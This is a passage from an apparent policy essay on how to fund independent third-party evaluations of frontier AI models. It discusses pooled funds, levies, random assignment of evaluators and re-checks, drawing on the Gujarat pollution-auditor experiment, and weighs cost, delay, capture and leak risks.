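Another proposal, from Koivula and Tlaie, would have AI companies still pay for evaluations, but through a common fund run by an independent non-profit that would choose and pay the evaluators. The non-profit would also set minimum qualifications, approve methods, and replace each company's evaluator after a fixed period so that neither side came to depend on the other.

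One proposal would have each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, close to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. A few such contributions would exceed the $71 million that METR raised in six months of 2026.

But capital spending may be the wrong basis for a levy. Google builds its own data centres, while Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and rent is not usually capital spending. A levy on all computing spending would be fairer. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments falling due in the year to September 2027, so at a rate of 0.05% it would pay about $35 million.

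The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That is a practical way to start, but if contributions are voluntary, a large company can threaten to leave after a critical report. In its report on outside assessments, the Forum recommends them "where appropriate", which gives developers wide discretion to decline. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, but only a government could impose one.

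A pooled fund would not guarantee evaluators access to models. If the fund assigned METR to a new model, the developer could still admit only Accenture, pay it directly and launch on time. The fund would therefore limit commercial influence much more if a law required developers to accept the evaluator it assigned.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Some industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

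They worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. The plants that stayed under the old system went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the 233 plants in the reformed group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
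- In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The change was modest, but it happened without any new limit on pollution. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could punish plants that broke the existing limit, and was more likely to do so in extreme cases.

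This is strong evidence that the old arrangement had distorted the auditors' reports, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any single reform, because the researchers made most of the changes at once. The improvement might have come mainly from the re-checks, the central payment, the random assignment of auditors or some combination.

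### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment, through a levy or a common fund, would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment could also work even if only two organisations can test a model for hacking ability, because neither can win the job by being lenient. It fails when only one organisation is qualified, as might happen with a specialised test of biological risks. The fund might then have to pay to train a second organisation before it could assign the test at random.

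An AI developer can normally turn away an evaluator because its models are secret before release, unlike Gujarat's plants, which had to accept the auditor they were assigned. Repeating an evaluation is also harder than measuring a chimney again, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a second evaluator arrives. Developers could be required to keep the tested checkpoint for a year.

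Re-checks are also less reliable when experts disagree about the right answer. Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator a gain of *G*, a second evaluator re-checks a share *r* of reports, and each re-check exposes a lenient report with probability *d*. A penalty *L* removes the expected gain if

*r* × *d* × *L* > *G*

If a lenient report would win an evaluator a new contract worth $500,000, and re-checkers examine 20% of reports and expose 90% of the lenient ones they examine, the penalty must exceed about $2.8 million to deter leniency. If they expose only 30%, because two honest evaluators could easily differ, the penalty must exceed about $8.3 million, which would bankrupt many evaluators. Re-checking 60% of reports would bring the necessary penalty back to about $2.8 million.

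Because there are few AI developers, with perhaps a few dozen major releases a year between them, a fund could re-check every major release. A second evaluator could also rescore saved transcripts of the first evaluator's tests, which would not require new access to the model. Rescoring would expose lenient scoring but not a choice of easy tests, so the second evaluator would also need to run a few tests of its own.

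Random assignment also reduces *G*. An evaluator that gets its next job by lottery gains little from pleasing the developer, though its staff may still hope to work there.

Researchers could not repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI companies, because there are too few developers to tell whether the change had worked, and each would know which group it was in. They could instead run a smaller trial on old or openly available models, with some evaluators paid by the developer and others by a fund. The trial would reveal something about how payment affects evaluations but little about how access does, because developers do not control access to a model once it is openly available.

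### Cost, delay, capture and leaks

Evaluators' fees are a small expense for the largest developers, and the Illinois law's $500 million threshold exempts smaller ones. Paperwork may be a more serious burden. Industry lobbyists objected to an earlier draft of the EU code, arguing that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from research. The objection is fair when nobody reads the reports, but it is weaker against a single report that outsiders need before a launch.

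Delaying a release could cost a developer much more than fees. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a four-week wait would cost the company about $340 million at its average revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Developers would therefore probably resist a compulsory testing period more strongly than a levy. Letting evaluators start on an earlier checkpoint would avoid part of the delay. A rule that applied to every developer would put none at a disadvantage, unless a foreign rival was not covered. Lawmakers would need to include a narrowly defined exemption for urgent security fixes.

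Licensed bodies may come to serve the companies they check. Fathom proposes government oversight to address this, but a government office can also grow close to an industry, especially if it relies on the industry for expertise or hires from it. The state could publish how often each body approves models and how often a re-check overturns its verdicts. A body that approved 95% of models when others approved 70% would at least have to explain the difference, though with so few models, such a gap could easily arise by chance.

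Developers object to outside evaluation mainly because they fear leaks, and rotating evaluators between rivals would increase that risk. Koivula and Tlaie propose secure test environments and encrypted analysis. Evaluators can also do the most sensitive work on the developer's own machines, which keeps the model on site but lets the developer control the equipment and watch them work. Allowing evaluators to keep their own notes and send findings directly to a regulator would reduce that control while still keeping the model on site.
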